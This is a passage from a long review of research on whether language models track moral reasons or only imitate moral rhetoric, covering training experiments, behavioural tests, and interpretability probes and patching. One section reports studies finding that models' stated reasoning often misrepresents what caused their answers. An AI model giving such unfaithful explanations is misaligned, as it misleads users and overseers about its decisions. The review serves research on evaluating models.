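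score = exp(s/τ) ÷ sum of exp(s/τ) for all three frameworks

where s is the model's rate of agreement with a framework and τ is a number that controls how much the formula exaggerates differences. If τ were 0.1, for example, a model that agreed with utilitarianism 70% of the time and with each of the others 30% of the time would score 0.96. An and Du also report the best score that each copy reached at any point in training, which flatters the results, since the deontological copy got worse after its peak.

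The new dilemmas come from the same collection as the training dilemmas, and another language model produced the frameworks' answers to both, though An and Du call the new ones out of distribution because they were not used in training. A model might get most of them right by following a crude rule, such as that utilitarians break prohibitions and deontologists keep them. An and Du also did not train a copy without the points for words, so their results cannot show that rewarding the reasoning helped.

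### Rewarding good arguments

A more ambitious reward would depend on the whole argument. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had a small Gemma model argue each one under several moral frameworks. The model wrote eight answers at a time, judged them in pairs, and received a higher reward for the winners. It was a reasonable judge, agreeing with human ratings 78.5% of the time when it gave a clear preference between arguments written by people.

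The researchers had expected that a model that learned to argue better would also judge better. They tested it on three existing sets of moral questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever told the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
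| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more decisive but no better at judging. It gave the same verdict more often when the options swapped places, but it also accepted users' assumptions more often. The second measure in the table resembles telling Ana's story once from her side and once from Ben's. The model sided with both narrators nearly half the time, and training barely changed this.

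The model also used "must" and "should" much more, and "because" less. Rewarding it for better arguments had produced a more commanding style with less explicit justification, which fits the broader suspicion that post-training teaches models only moral rhetoric.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a logic program to check that no action in each dilemma could satisfy both duties. But their method treated every duty as absolute, so, as they note, it could not express the idea that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise. Someone has to grasp that idea to see why Ana did the right thing. The only training signal for weighing the duties correctly was the model's own evaluation of its arguments.

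The researchers trained one small model, once for each version of the method, so a larger model or an independent judge might produce a different result. The study also provides little evidence about next-token prediction, which has a different objective. A model trained to predict a forum is penalized for predicting an eloquent argument when the writer gives a clumsy but relevant one. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues do show that moral argument can become more consistent, and more attractive to a judge, without better moral judgment.

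### An experiment with matched training text

None of these experiments compares models trained on the same moral text with and without its reasons. A researcher could do that by training a new model on each of three copies of a large text collection. The first copy would keep the moral reasons people gave. The second would keep the verdicts but replace the reasons with unrelated text of the same length. The third would keep all the reasons but attach them to the wrong cases.

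The researchers would do better to shuffle reasons only between comments that reach the same verdict. If a defence of Ana ended up under a comment condemning her, the model might learn only that people argue incoherently about morality. With the better method, "Ana did the right thing" might then be followed by "because the children had already eaten". Approving comments would still contain excuses and condemning comments would still contain complaints, but the reasons would no longer fit the facts.

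On the invented forum, tracking reasons instead of ignoring them saved 1.93 bits per comment, of which only 0.25 came from the verdict. In either altered copy, the saving would be just those 0.25 bits. The incentive to track reasons would therefore be nearly eight times as large in the original copy, although a keyword rule could still achieve much of the saving there.

The test should therefore use new cases in which keywords and reasons support different verdicts, such as the one about the hospital porter with an old thumb injury, and measure verdicts separately from justifications. If the model trained on the original copy gave better verdicts on these cases than both of the others, that would be good evidence that predicting reasons helps a model learn how they bear on a verdict. If it did no better than the model trained on shuffled reasons, any advantage over the model without reasons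 would probably come from exposure to moral vocabulary. If it wrote better justifications but gave the same verdicts as the others, it would have learned how people defend their views without learning to judge new cases.

If all three models did equally well, that might be because reasons are easy to learn from other sources. Novels and news reports show what happens to injured people whom nobody helps, and Cushman and Young's work suggests that some moral distinctions depend on how people represent events in general. This is also the main practical difficulty, because moral reasons appear in so many kinds of writing that any automatic method of removing them would miss many.

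Shuffling also makes text harder to predict, which could make a model worse overall. Researchers could check for this by shuffling nonmoral explanations, such as those in car repair manuals, in another copy of the training text. A cheaper version of the experiment could use an artificial world like Andreas's encyclopedia, with invented writers who judge cases by principles the researchers have chosen. The researchers would know the correct answer to every new case, but success in a simple world might not carry over to real moral disputes.

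Another way to control a model's training data is to exclude everything written after a certain date. Text from before 1900, for example, contains no opinions on whether employers may read their workers' e-mails. If someone explained e-mail to a model trained only on that text and asked it this question, a sensible answer would have to come from what the model had learned about letters, trust and privacy.

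In a related experiment, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *ProgressGym*) trained two models for each century from the 13th to the 21st on text from that century, then measured the models' values with moral questions. But they started from Llama 3 models, whose training data already included a great deal of modern text, so even the 13th-century models had been trained on modern moral arguments. The questions also measured which values a model favoured, though a model can favour privacy without being able to work out what privacy implies about e-mail.

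## Behavioural tests of whether models find, apply and act on moral reasons

Few researchers can afford to train a large model on several altered versions of its text, so most test finished models. They give a model a moral question and examine its verdict, its reasons or its choice. But a model can produce a good answer either by working out what matters in the case or by writing what people usually write about cases that look similar.

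Nearly all these models have had post-training, so their failures are a little easier to interpret than their successes. A failure suggests that prediction and post-training together did not teach the skill.

### Good answers and good reasons

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. A model might perform well without being competent if it only imitates moral reasoning. They call this the facsimile problem.

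*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that we often attribute a person's good performance to their competence. Somebody who can explain why Ana was right to miss lunch can probably also judge the version with Ben's insulin, since hardly anyone has memorised enough moral commentary to answer without thinking. A language model may have memorised that much.

Joshua May, a philosopher and one of the roadmap's co-authors, described the proposed tests in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. The questions should be new and designed to mislead a model that guesses what people want to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a situation few people are likely to have written about. Researchers should also repeat each question in different words and formats, because some models have given opposite answers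 to the same question in multiple-choice and short-answer form. They should also vary the facts of a case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while telling the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday makes no difference.

Most of these tests look for failures, and *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes the approach as adversarial and disconfirming. But swapping facts can also provide positive evidence. A model can pass every test that swaps an irrelevant fact, such as Monday for Tuesday, by never changing its verdict. If a model passes those tests and also changes its verdict for the surprise party and many other relevant facts, it is less likely to be ignoring the reasons.

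### Understanding an argument or recognising it

An older experiment shows how misleading a test can be without such checks. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested whether BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, could choose the premise that an argument needs. For example, "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" depends on the premise that it is bad to get wet. After extra training on 1,210 arguments, BERT chose correctly 77% of the time in its best run, only three percentage points below people with no training in the task.

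Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the two candidate premises alone, without the arguments they were meant to support. It still reached 71% accuracy. One of the cues was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two premises in 64% of the questions. Choosing that premise gave the right answer in 61% of those questions.

To remove the cues, they added a copy of each question with the claim reversed, so that the wrong premise became the right one.

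| | Original question | Reversed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Right premise | Other search engines do not send users to Google | All other search engines send users to Google |
| Wrong premise | All other search engines send users to Google | Other search engines do not send users to Google |

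Every word in the premises now counts equally for and against each answer. BERT averaged 50% on these questions, the same as chance, and its best run reached 53%.

BERT relied on the strongest cue less than a much simpler model did, and it had learned when to ignore that cue, much like the patched keyword rule on the invented forum. What it had learned was therefore subtler than "choose the premise with 'not' in it".

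BERT is long out of date, and it probably learned these cues from the 1,210 extra examples, so its failure doesn't show what current models have learned from predicting text. The closest recent test is by Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* They gave models either the premises or the conclusion of moral arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and tested whether the models could recover the other part. In one argument, the premises are that it can be rational to refuse a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure, and that refusing would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered. The conclusion is that pleasure isn't the only thing of intrinsic value.

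Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are right) with recall (the share of the right claims that it found). The format accounts for much of this apparently poor performance. A model that lists the one correct conclusion along with three wrong ones has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of only 0.4. When Kierans and colleagues told models how many premises to list, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.510 to 0.662 on those questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.488 to 0.665.

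Kierans and colleagues also removed the passage from the encyclopedia, leaving only the premises. Scores barely fell, and Gemini's rose by 0.13 to 0.27. They conclude that the models already knew these famous arguments. That may well be true, but the result doesn't establish it, because a good reader who had never met the argument could work out the conclusion from the premises. BERT, by contrast, had nothing to reason from once Niven and Kao hid the argument. Separating memory from inference would require testing the models on new arguments. The study also has no human score for comparison, and the language model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with a human grader.

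### Noticing what matters

A philosophical argument states its premises, but in ordinary life people first have to notice which facts are relevant. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that most test cases give the model only the relevant facts, leaving out details such as the weather and the furniture. The cases also use words like "steal" and "save" that make clear what is at stake.

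Suppose Ana's story began with the roadworks, the song on the radio and the cake she had bought, and mentioned in passing a man sitting against the crash barrier with his hand pressed to his side. A model that relies on the words "injured" and "hospital" might write at length about the promise and overlook the man.

Kilov and colleagues compared six models with people on two sets of 12 cases. The first set came from published research. For the second, they took cases from an unpublished collection, removed the morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Nearly 600 people judged each set, choosing the better of two answers on five skills, including identifying the relevant features, weighing them and reaching a clear conclusion.

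On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the people on any skill, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. On the new cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model did significantly worse than the people at identifying what mattered. The other three models did about as well as the people, and none of the six was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

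Models that used loaded words as a shortcut would be expected to show a drop of this kind, so the results are some evidence that three of the models did so. But the drop was modest. Converted to probabilities, the study's log-odds imply that judges would prefer Claude's list of relevant features to a person's about 41% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4o's on the published cases. The new cases also had added details and were not in the models' training data, so either of those differences, rather than the missing words, might have caused the drop.

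It is also unclear how well the judges could recognise moral skill. Professional philosophers also answered the new cases and did no better than other people on any of the five measures. Philosophers may have no special skill at such cases, or the judges may have preferred answers written in a familiar style. Kilov and colleagues also compared the models with the best human answer to each case, not with a typical one. All six models are from early 2025 or before, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

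### Checklists of considerations

Comparing answers in pairs takes a lot of human labour. *MoReBench* (2025) uses checklists instead. Philosophers and other specialists in ethics wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Some test whether an answer identifies a particular consideration, and others whether it explains how the considerations interact, offers useful advice or avoids recommending harm. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a language model checks whether an answer meets it.

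A model can't do well on this test just by guessing which verdict the specialists favour. When two groups of experts wrote good answers to 30 of the dilemmas, arguing for opposite conclusions, their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55. A model could still do well by mentioning every possible consideration, so the researchers also report a score that penalises length, under which an answer twice as long needs twice the original score to tie. This discourages padding but doesn't distinguish considerations the model weighed from those it merely listed.

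Zhu and Lazar (2026) report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that strong models satisfied only about 60% to 75% of the criteria on the specialists' checklist. They think the test underestimates the models, because nobody fits every relevant consideration into one answer. No human took the same test, so a score of 60% might be better or worse than a person's. Zhu and Lazar also had the models write the checklist themselves, as the specialists had, and measured how much of the human checklist each model's version covered.

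| Model | Human criteria covered by its checklist | Score for its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models know which considerations matter but don't always mention them. This is plausible, but the results for the two small models raise a doubt about the measure. Either a model with three billion weights is nearly as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro at finding the considerations in a dilemma, or the measure is too easy. A model might cover much of any checklist with items that suit almost every dilemma, such as considering everyone affected, respecting people's choices, being honest and thinking about the long term. One could test for this by comparing each human checklist with one the model wrote for a different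 dilemma. If the mismatched checklist still covered 70% of the criteria, most of the coverage would have little to do with the specific dilemma.

Zhu and Lazar's next finding gives some support to this suspicion. Across 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 criteria that only the models wrote and 2,542 that only the specialists wrote. But the largest group of the models' extra criteria (2,559) concerned practical wisdom and framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting both sides fairly, which are good habits in any dilemma. The specialists more often added effects particular to the case, such as damage to someone's career or to a relationship.

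Finally, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite the human criteria that were too specific by *MoReBench*'s own standards, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. The rewrite changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3. A small Gemma model then scored 89.0, higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 84.2.

To take an invented example, such a rewrite might change "Notes that Ana could have phoned Ben from the hospital" to "considers what Ana owes Ben". The general version is fairer to a model that mentions an apology instead, but it is also easier to satisfy without noticing that Ana could have phoned. We would expect a higher score after the rewrite if the original criteria were too fussy, but also if the models were relying on generalities. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the weighing of considerations, and that their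 results do not show whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

### Changing one fact

Most of these studies compare a model's answer with a good one. Others compare a model's answers with each other, and some have found inconsistencies. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

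A later result is more favourable to the models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) made three kinds of morally irrelevant change to 1,000 cases and had eight models list the features that mattered. The changes often affected how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. As the paper acknowledges, such tests are better at detecting failure than at confirming success. A model that gave the same generic list for every case would pass easily.

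So a good test also needs changes that should make a difference. The simplest design is a minimal pair, in which two versions of a case share all their wording except for one fact. Suppose that when Ana finds the injured man, he has already called for help, and the story continues in one of two ways:

- "An ambulance would reach him in two hours."
- "An ambulance would reach him in two minutes."

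If the ambulance will take two hours, Ana has a strong reason to drive the injured man to hospital. If it will take two minutes, she could wait with him until it comes and still make it to lunch, so she has much less excuse for breaking her promise. Both versions mention the injury, the ambulance, the hospital and the promise, so a model that judges Ana by those words alone will give the same verdict in each case.

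A model might still pass by associating "hours" with approval. We can rule this out by reversing the case, as Niven and Kao did, so that Ana drives past the man and keeps her promise to Ben. Her conduct is now less acceptable with the two-hour wait than with the two-minute wait.

To score the answers, researchers could adapt a method from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. End the story with "What Ana did was morally", add up the probabilities that the model gives to words such as "right" and "acceptable", and subtract the probabilities of words such as "wrong" and "bad". This works on base models, because it uses only next-token probabilities and requires no instructions or explanations. (It does need some care. In one small model, evaluative words got only 2% to 16% of the probability when the sentence did not include "morally", and two introductory sentences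 raised this to between 31% and 63%.)

The scores below are invented.

| What Ana does | Ambulance due in | Model that tracks the reason | Model that adds up word cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives the man to hospital | Two hours | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Drives the man to hospital | Two minutes | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Drives on to lunch | Two hours | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Drives on to lunch | Two minutes | 0.2 | −0.3 |

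Both models approve of Ana when she helps a man who would otherwise wait two hours, and disapprove when she leaves him. A test with only those cases could not tell them apart. The useful number is how much the effect of the wait depends on what Ana does:

(score for helping, hours − score for helping, minutes) − (score for driving on, hours − score for driving on, minutes)

For the model that tracks the reason, this is 0.5 − (−0.7) = 1.2. For the other model it is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, because "hours" has the same effect whatever Ana does. The test assumes only that a longer wait counts in favour of helping and against driving on, so nobody has to decide exactly how much blame Ana deserves. This helps when even philosophers' answers don't provide a clear standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of by comparison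 with people.

The four stories exclude any rule that adds up the effects of separate words, but not a rule about combinations of words. Plenty of news reports condemn people who left someone waiting hours for an ambulance, so a model could have learned that "drove on" and "hours" together go with blame. Testers can address this by varying many facts in many wordings. The man might have a sprain instead of a wound, or a passing doctor might be treating him, or Ben might be waiting for his insulin. The keyword rule would need an addition for each new kind of fact, and the model would have to have learned all the additions before the test. If it got fifty unfamiliar changes right, the simpler explanation would be that it represents how badly the man needs Ana's help. The test should also include irrelevant changes, such as the colour of the ambulance, to check that the model isn't reacting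 to every detail.

Some pairs of cases test less than the ambulance stories, in which neither "minutes" nor "hours" is a moral word. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* includes a pair in which someone either comforts or mocks a crying child. "Mocking" is already a word of criticism, so a model can get the verdict right from word associations alone. The pair still suits the paper's purpose, which is to locate the parts of a model that affect moral judgments.

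The same stories can also test what a model does, if researchers put it in Ana's place and have it choose whether to stop. They would need to measure both verdicts and choices, because Reblitz-Richardson's models sometimes chose what they had judged to be wrong. If the length of the wait affected a model's verdicts but not its choices, the model would have learned to take the wait into account when judging other people but not when acting itself.

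### Does the stated reason fit the verdict?

A model could pass the tests described so far without explaining its verdicts. When it does explain a verdict, the reason it gives may be unrelated to that verdict.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) classified the reasons that models gave in more than 600 versions of the trolley problem. Advanced models appealed more to duties when the scenario was balanced and more to consequences when it was imbalanced. This could be sensible because, as Ross argued about promises, a duty may settle the matter when the results would be equally good either way. But a model that chose first and then looked for a defence could produce the same pattern, because it could easily justify a choice that saved more lives by saying so, and would need another justification for a choice that didn't.

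It can help to compare the reasoning a model writes before a choice with the explanation it writes afterwards. If the model cites duties beforehand and consequences afterwards, at least one of the accounts leaves out something important. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the model can repeat the reasoning it has already written. Reasoning written first also doesn't necessarily determine the choice, since the story may have made one verdict very likely before the model wrote anything.

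In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. They call this "moral ventriloquism". They collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma and one about a broken promise. A language model then assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages are about punishment and self-interest, the middle ones about social expectations and rules, and the highest about abstract principles.

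The models gave answers at the two highest stages 86% of the time, compared with about 20% for human adults. About half of adults are at Stage 4, which accounted for only 10% of the models' answers. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged 5.17, and answers about the broken promise averaged 5.40 across all the models.

Models evidently write about these dilemmas in a more principled style than most people do. Kasat and colleagues suggest that post-training is responsible, but this is less clear because all 13 models had been post-trained. The style might come from learning to predict text. Philosophers and psychologists wrote much of the text about the Heinz dilemma, and a base model that imitated them would also score highly. The closest thing to a control was a Qwen model specialised for coding, which used fewer moral words. Kasat and colleagues describe its stage scores as lower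 too, but it scored 5.33, higher than GPT-4o (5.22) and another Qwen model of similar size (5.00).

Kasat and colleagues also found that the models' stages hardly varied between dilemmas, and they describe the responses as "logically indistinguishable". That description goes too far, because two answers could both belong to Stage 5 without sharing a premise. One might appeal to the right to life of Heinz's wife and another to the trust that promises depend on. According to the paper, the statistic behind the claim treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters. It therefore mainly measures whether the same models score relatively high on every dilemma, and doesn't compare the content of their answers.

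The size of the difference between models and people is also uncertain. One caption gives a divergence from the human distribution of 0.20 to 0.76, depending on the model, while another gives values above 0.60 for every model. The pooled percentages give a divergence of about 0.36 bits, or 0.60 after taking the square root, as some software does. The reversal of the human pattern is large on any of these figures, but the paper's claim that no model comes close to the human distribution depends on which range is right.

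The most relevant result is the association between reasoning and choice, which was 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). With two equally common kinds of reasoning and two equally common choices, this would mean that they matched about 80% of the time. The mismatches were concentrated in certain models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which tended to give high-stage reasons but make choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. The largest models trained for reasoning did best.

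The association would be near zero if models took their verdicts and justifications from unconnected sets of patterns, so the result counts against that. But it doesn't show that the reasons produced the choices. As with the 100 comments on Ana's case, a model that chose first and then wrote a fitting defence could produce the same combinations.

The mismatches are also hard to interpret, because choices don't belong to stages the way reasons do. Heinz might steal the drug out of respect for life or because he would be lonely without his wife. Judging a choice to be at a lower stage than its justification requires assuming that a certain principle leads to a certain act. The mismatch would be clearer if a model wrote that the man's need outweighs the lunch and then recommended driving on.

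### Did the stated reason produce the verdict?

An explanation is faithful if it names what determined the answer. A model can give a reason that fits its verdict but played no part in producing it. Kasat and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that models' explanations are often unfaithful. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's step-by-step reasoning can systematically misrepresent what caused its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported the same problem in models trained to reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

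One could test this for moral verdicts by adding a fact that shouldn't matter and checking whether the model mentions it when it changes the verdict. Suppose 100 people ask a model about stories like Ana's, then ask again after mentioning that the promise-breaker is their sister, and 40 of the verdicts become more lenient. If the model mentions the sister in only 10 of those 40 explanations and cites only injuries and lunches in the rest, then 30 explanations are unfaithful because they leave out the fact that changed the verdict.

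Next-token training gives a base model little incentive to do better, because describing its own calculations would not reduce its loss.

But an unfaithful explanation doesn't show that the verdict came from a shortcut. A model could respond to how badly the man needs help but give a stock phrase about kindness when asked to explain its verdict, much as people in Cushman and colleagues' experiment followed a principle they couldn't state. The minimal pair would detect this sensitivity even if the explanation didn't mention it, which is one reason to measure verdicts and explanations separately.

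*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* challenges the model's defence of its verdict with a set of critical questions for each type of argument, on the theory that an imitation should break down when someone questions its individual steps. This may underestimate imitation, because moral text is full of objections and replies. A model that has learned what people say when challenged can keep answering for some time without using any of it to reach a verdict.

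A more revealing test changes the fact that the model cites. If the model approves of Ana because the man could have died, the next version can give him only a sprained wrist. If it now approves because he would have waited two hours for help, a third version can shorten the wait to two minutes. If it then approves because Ana is kind, its earlier reasons start to look like excuses. One switch proves little, since Ana may have had two sufficient reasons. But if the model approves just as strongly once both the danger and the delay are gone, it was not relying on either of them.

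## Evidence from inside the models

Changing the facts of Ana's case can show that a model's verdict depends on them, but not how the model gets from the facts to the verdict. When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine the computation in between. They have found that models trained only on prediction distinguish several kinds of moral concern, and that the components that produce moral verdicts also produce verdicts on bad manners and careless packing. Both sides of the argument can cite this second finding as support.

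### Reading an internal state and replacing it

A language model represents each token in a text as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer updates. In a small model the list might have 2,048 numbers. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state, and components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens to that state.

To build a probe for unfairness, a researcher collects sentences that describe something unfair, along with similar sentences that don't, and records the model's hidden state, a list of numbers, for each. An algorithm then finds a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for the unfair sentences and low for the others. If the weights also sort new sentences correctly, the hidden state contains information about unfairness. The weights define a direction in the space of possible hidden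 states, and researchers can compare the directions for different concepts.

As with the Othello probes, being able to read information from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini used the output of ten attention heads that strongly affect a model's verdicts to tell whether a phrase raised a question of morality, prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, with 83% accuracy. They did equally well with ten heads picked at random, which hardly affect the verdicts.

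Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information. The researchers run a model on "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and save the output of one attention head. They then run it on the same sentence with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting", but replace that head's output with the saved one. Suppose the model's score for mocking, on the scale from the ambulance stories, rises from −0.4 to −0.3. Nothing else about the run has changed, so the replacement must have caused the rise.

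Patching shows that the head's output matters to the answer, but not what the head computes. A related method, steering, adds a direction to the hidden state and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the direction can affect the answer, but the model may not normally rely on it. Studies that only observe a model show even less. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) records which neurons become active on moral prompts and relates the pattern to the model's verdicts, but it presents its explanations as hypotheses.

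### Moral categories in base models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined three base models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, which had learned everything they contained from predicting text. The study trained a separate probe for each of six moral categories: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer. But the probes for the smallest model were at least 94% accurate at the first layer, where a model has hardly begun to combine the words of a sentence. Much of what they detected may therefore have been vocabulary.

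The study mainly examines how the six directions relate, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was 0.26 for the six moral directions and 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, tested in the same way. So the moral categories have something in common but are distinct. If the models had only a general detector for moral content, the six directions would nearly coincide.

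They may have emotion in common rather than morality. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, and only one of the six non-moral concepts, sentiment, had much to do with emotion. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that separating morality from emotion would take another set of sentences that are emotional but not moral.

The data set is also small, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote it. Each probe learned 2,049 numbers from 64 sentences. The study repeated part of the analysis with 30 short stories that psychologists had written and tested on people. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the directions for the same category in the two data sets had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21. With the same method, directions for *different* categories within the model-written data had an average similarity of about 0.41. Having only five stories per category would lower the similarity between data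 sets, but the directions still seem to depend a good deal on who wrote the sentences.

Moral Foundations Theory, the psychological theory that supplies the categories, predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The study found no sign of this grouping, but its test could not have reached significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. There are only ten ways to split six categories into two groups of three, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10.

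The shared structure appears early in training. The six directions were nearly unrelated at the start (similarity 0.06). Their similarity had peaked at 0.34 by step 5,000, when the probes were about 97% accurate, and then drifted down to 0.29 by step 36,000. This timing suggests that the categories, like grammar and common phrases, are among the easier things to learn. It is little evidence about the rarer cases that separate tracking reasons from following keywords.

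Ana's case sets one moral concern against another, as do the study's 300 dilemmas. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair of categories, the study trained a probe to tell dilemmas from neutral text, then measured how much of the resulting direction the two categories could account for. The average was about 12%, compared with 4% for unrelated categories.

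Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the conflict itself, which the model leaves unresolved. The probes can't support this, because they only had to detect a dilemma, not indicate which side should win. The study also found that much of the difference between the dilemmas and the simpler moral sentences probably comes from style, since the dilemmas are little stories. A probe might detect that Ana's story involves both a promise and an injury, but it wouldn't show whether the model has weighed them.

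### Pushing on a moral direction

Such directions may affect what a model says. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the direction for one category disturbed the model's continuations about that category more than those about other categories. Reblitz-Richardson calls this result preliminary and did not compare it with the effect of removing a random direction.

Yu and colleagues offer stronger evidence. They computed each direction by subtracting a model's average hidden state for breaches of social convention from its average for breaches of a moral norm, which helps separate morality from manners. They then added each direction while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added.

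So the directions can influence moral answers, but the questionnaire only asks about general values. Pushing a model towards loyalty could raise its agreement with statements about loyalty without affecting how it judges a case where loyalty matters. The directions also separated real Reddit posts much less cleanly than Reblitz-Richardson's probes separated model-written sentences. The weakest directions would rank a post about the relevant concern above another post only slightly more than 55% of the time.

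Information can also be easiest to read at a layer where changing it has little effect. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral questions in four steps, and had another model score how much each step drew on five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Their probes recovered this mixture best at layer 63 of 81 in a Llama model and layer 17 of 81 in a Qwen model. But they estimated that steering at layers 6 and 1, respectively, would do the most to stop the models from switching frameworks. Their estimates of steering's effect are only upper bounds, because the researchers altered saved hidden states without running the rest of the model.

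Huang and colleagues also steered the models while the models were writing. Without steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one framework. Steering increased this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but turned Llama's 1.3-point advantage into a 0.2-point disadvantage. The researchers ran the steered models in a compressed form and the unsteered ones at full precision, so the compression may explain part of the change. Their results show that a model's hidden state contains information about the frameworks in its reasoning, but it remains unclear what effect that information has on the verdict.

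### Mocking a child and forgetting a tent

A head that changes the verdict on mocking a child might respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or just to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues set out to separate these possibilities. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other, and had five people rate them without knowing the purpose. Of the 227 pairs they kept, 80 were moral and 107 involved some other standard:

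- prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip)
- etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party)
- taste (trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion)
- evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it).

The other 40 described things, such as a harvest, without judging anyone.

They tested 14 models, half of them base models and half post-trained. In each model, they took the ten attention heads that had seemed most specific to morality in an earlier comparison with neutral phrases, and measured these heads' share of the total effect of all heads. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the share was the same for moral pairs, such as those about cruelty, as for pairs about other standards, such as those for tents and hedges (a ratio of 1.00). Without that word, the share was slightly smaller for moral pairs (a ratio of 0.90).

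The models depended on these heads. With "morally" in the prompt, disabling them typically removed 23% of a model's preference for the better version of a moral pair and 28% for the other standards. On 400 one-sentence scenarios from an existing test of moral judgment, disabling the ten heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while disabling ten random heads removed 1% to 3%.

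When the prompt didn't include "morally", the heads weren't even specific to conduct. They contributed as much to the difference between winning and losing a raffle, where nobody deserves blame for losing, as to the difference between good and bad behaviour.

Liga and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a large set of separate features. Many features that had seemed moral responded mainly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. They activated almost as strongly on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on a moral phrase, and barely activated on moral phrases without the word. Someone who tested only sentences ending in "is morally" could have mistaken these features for moral concepts.

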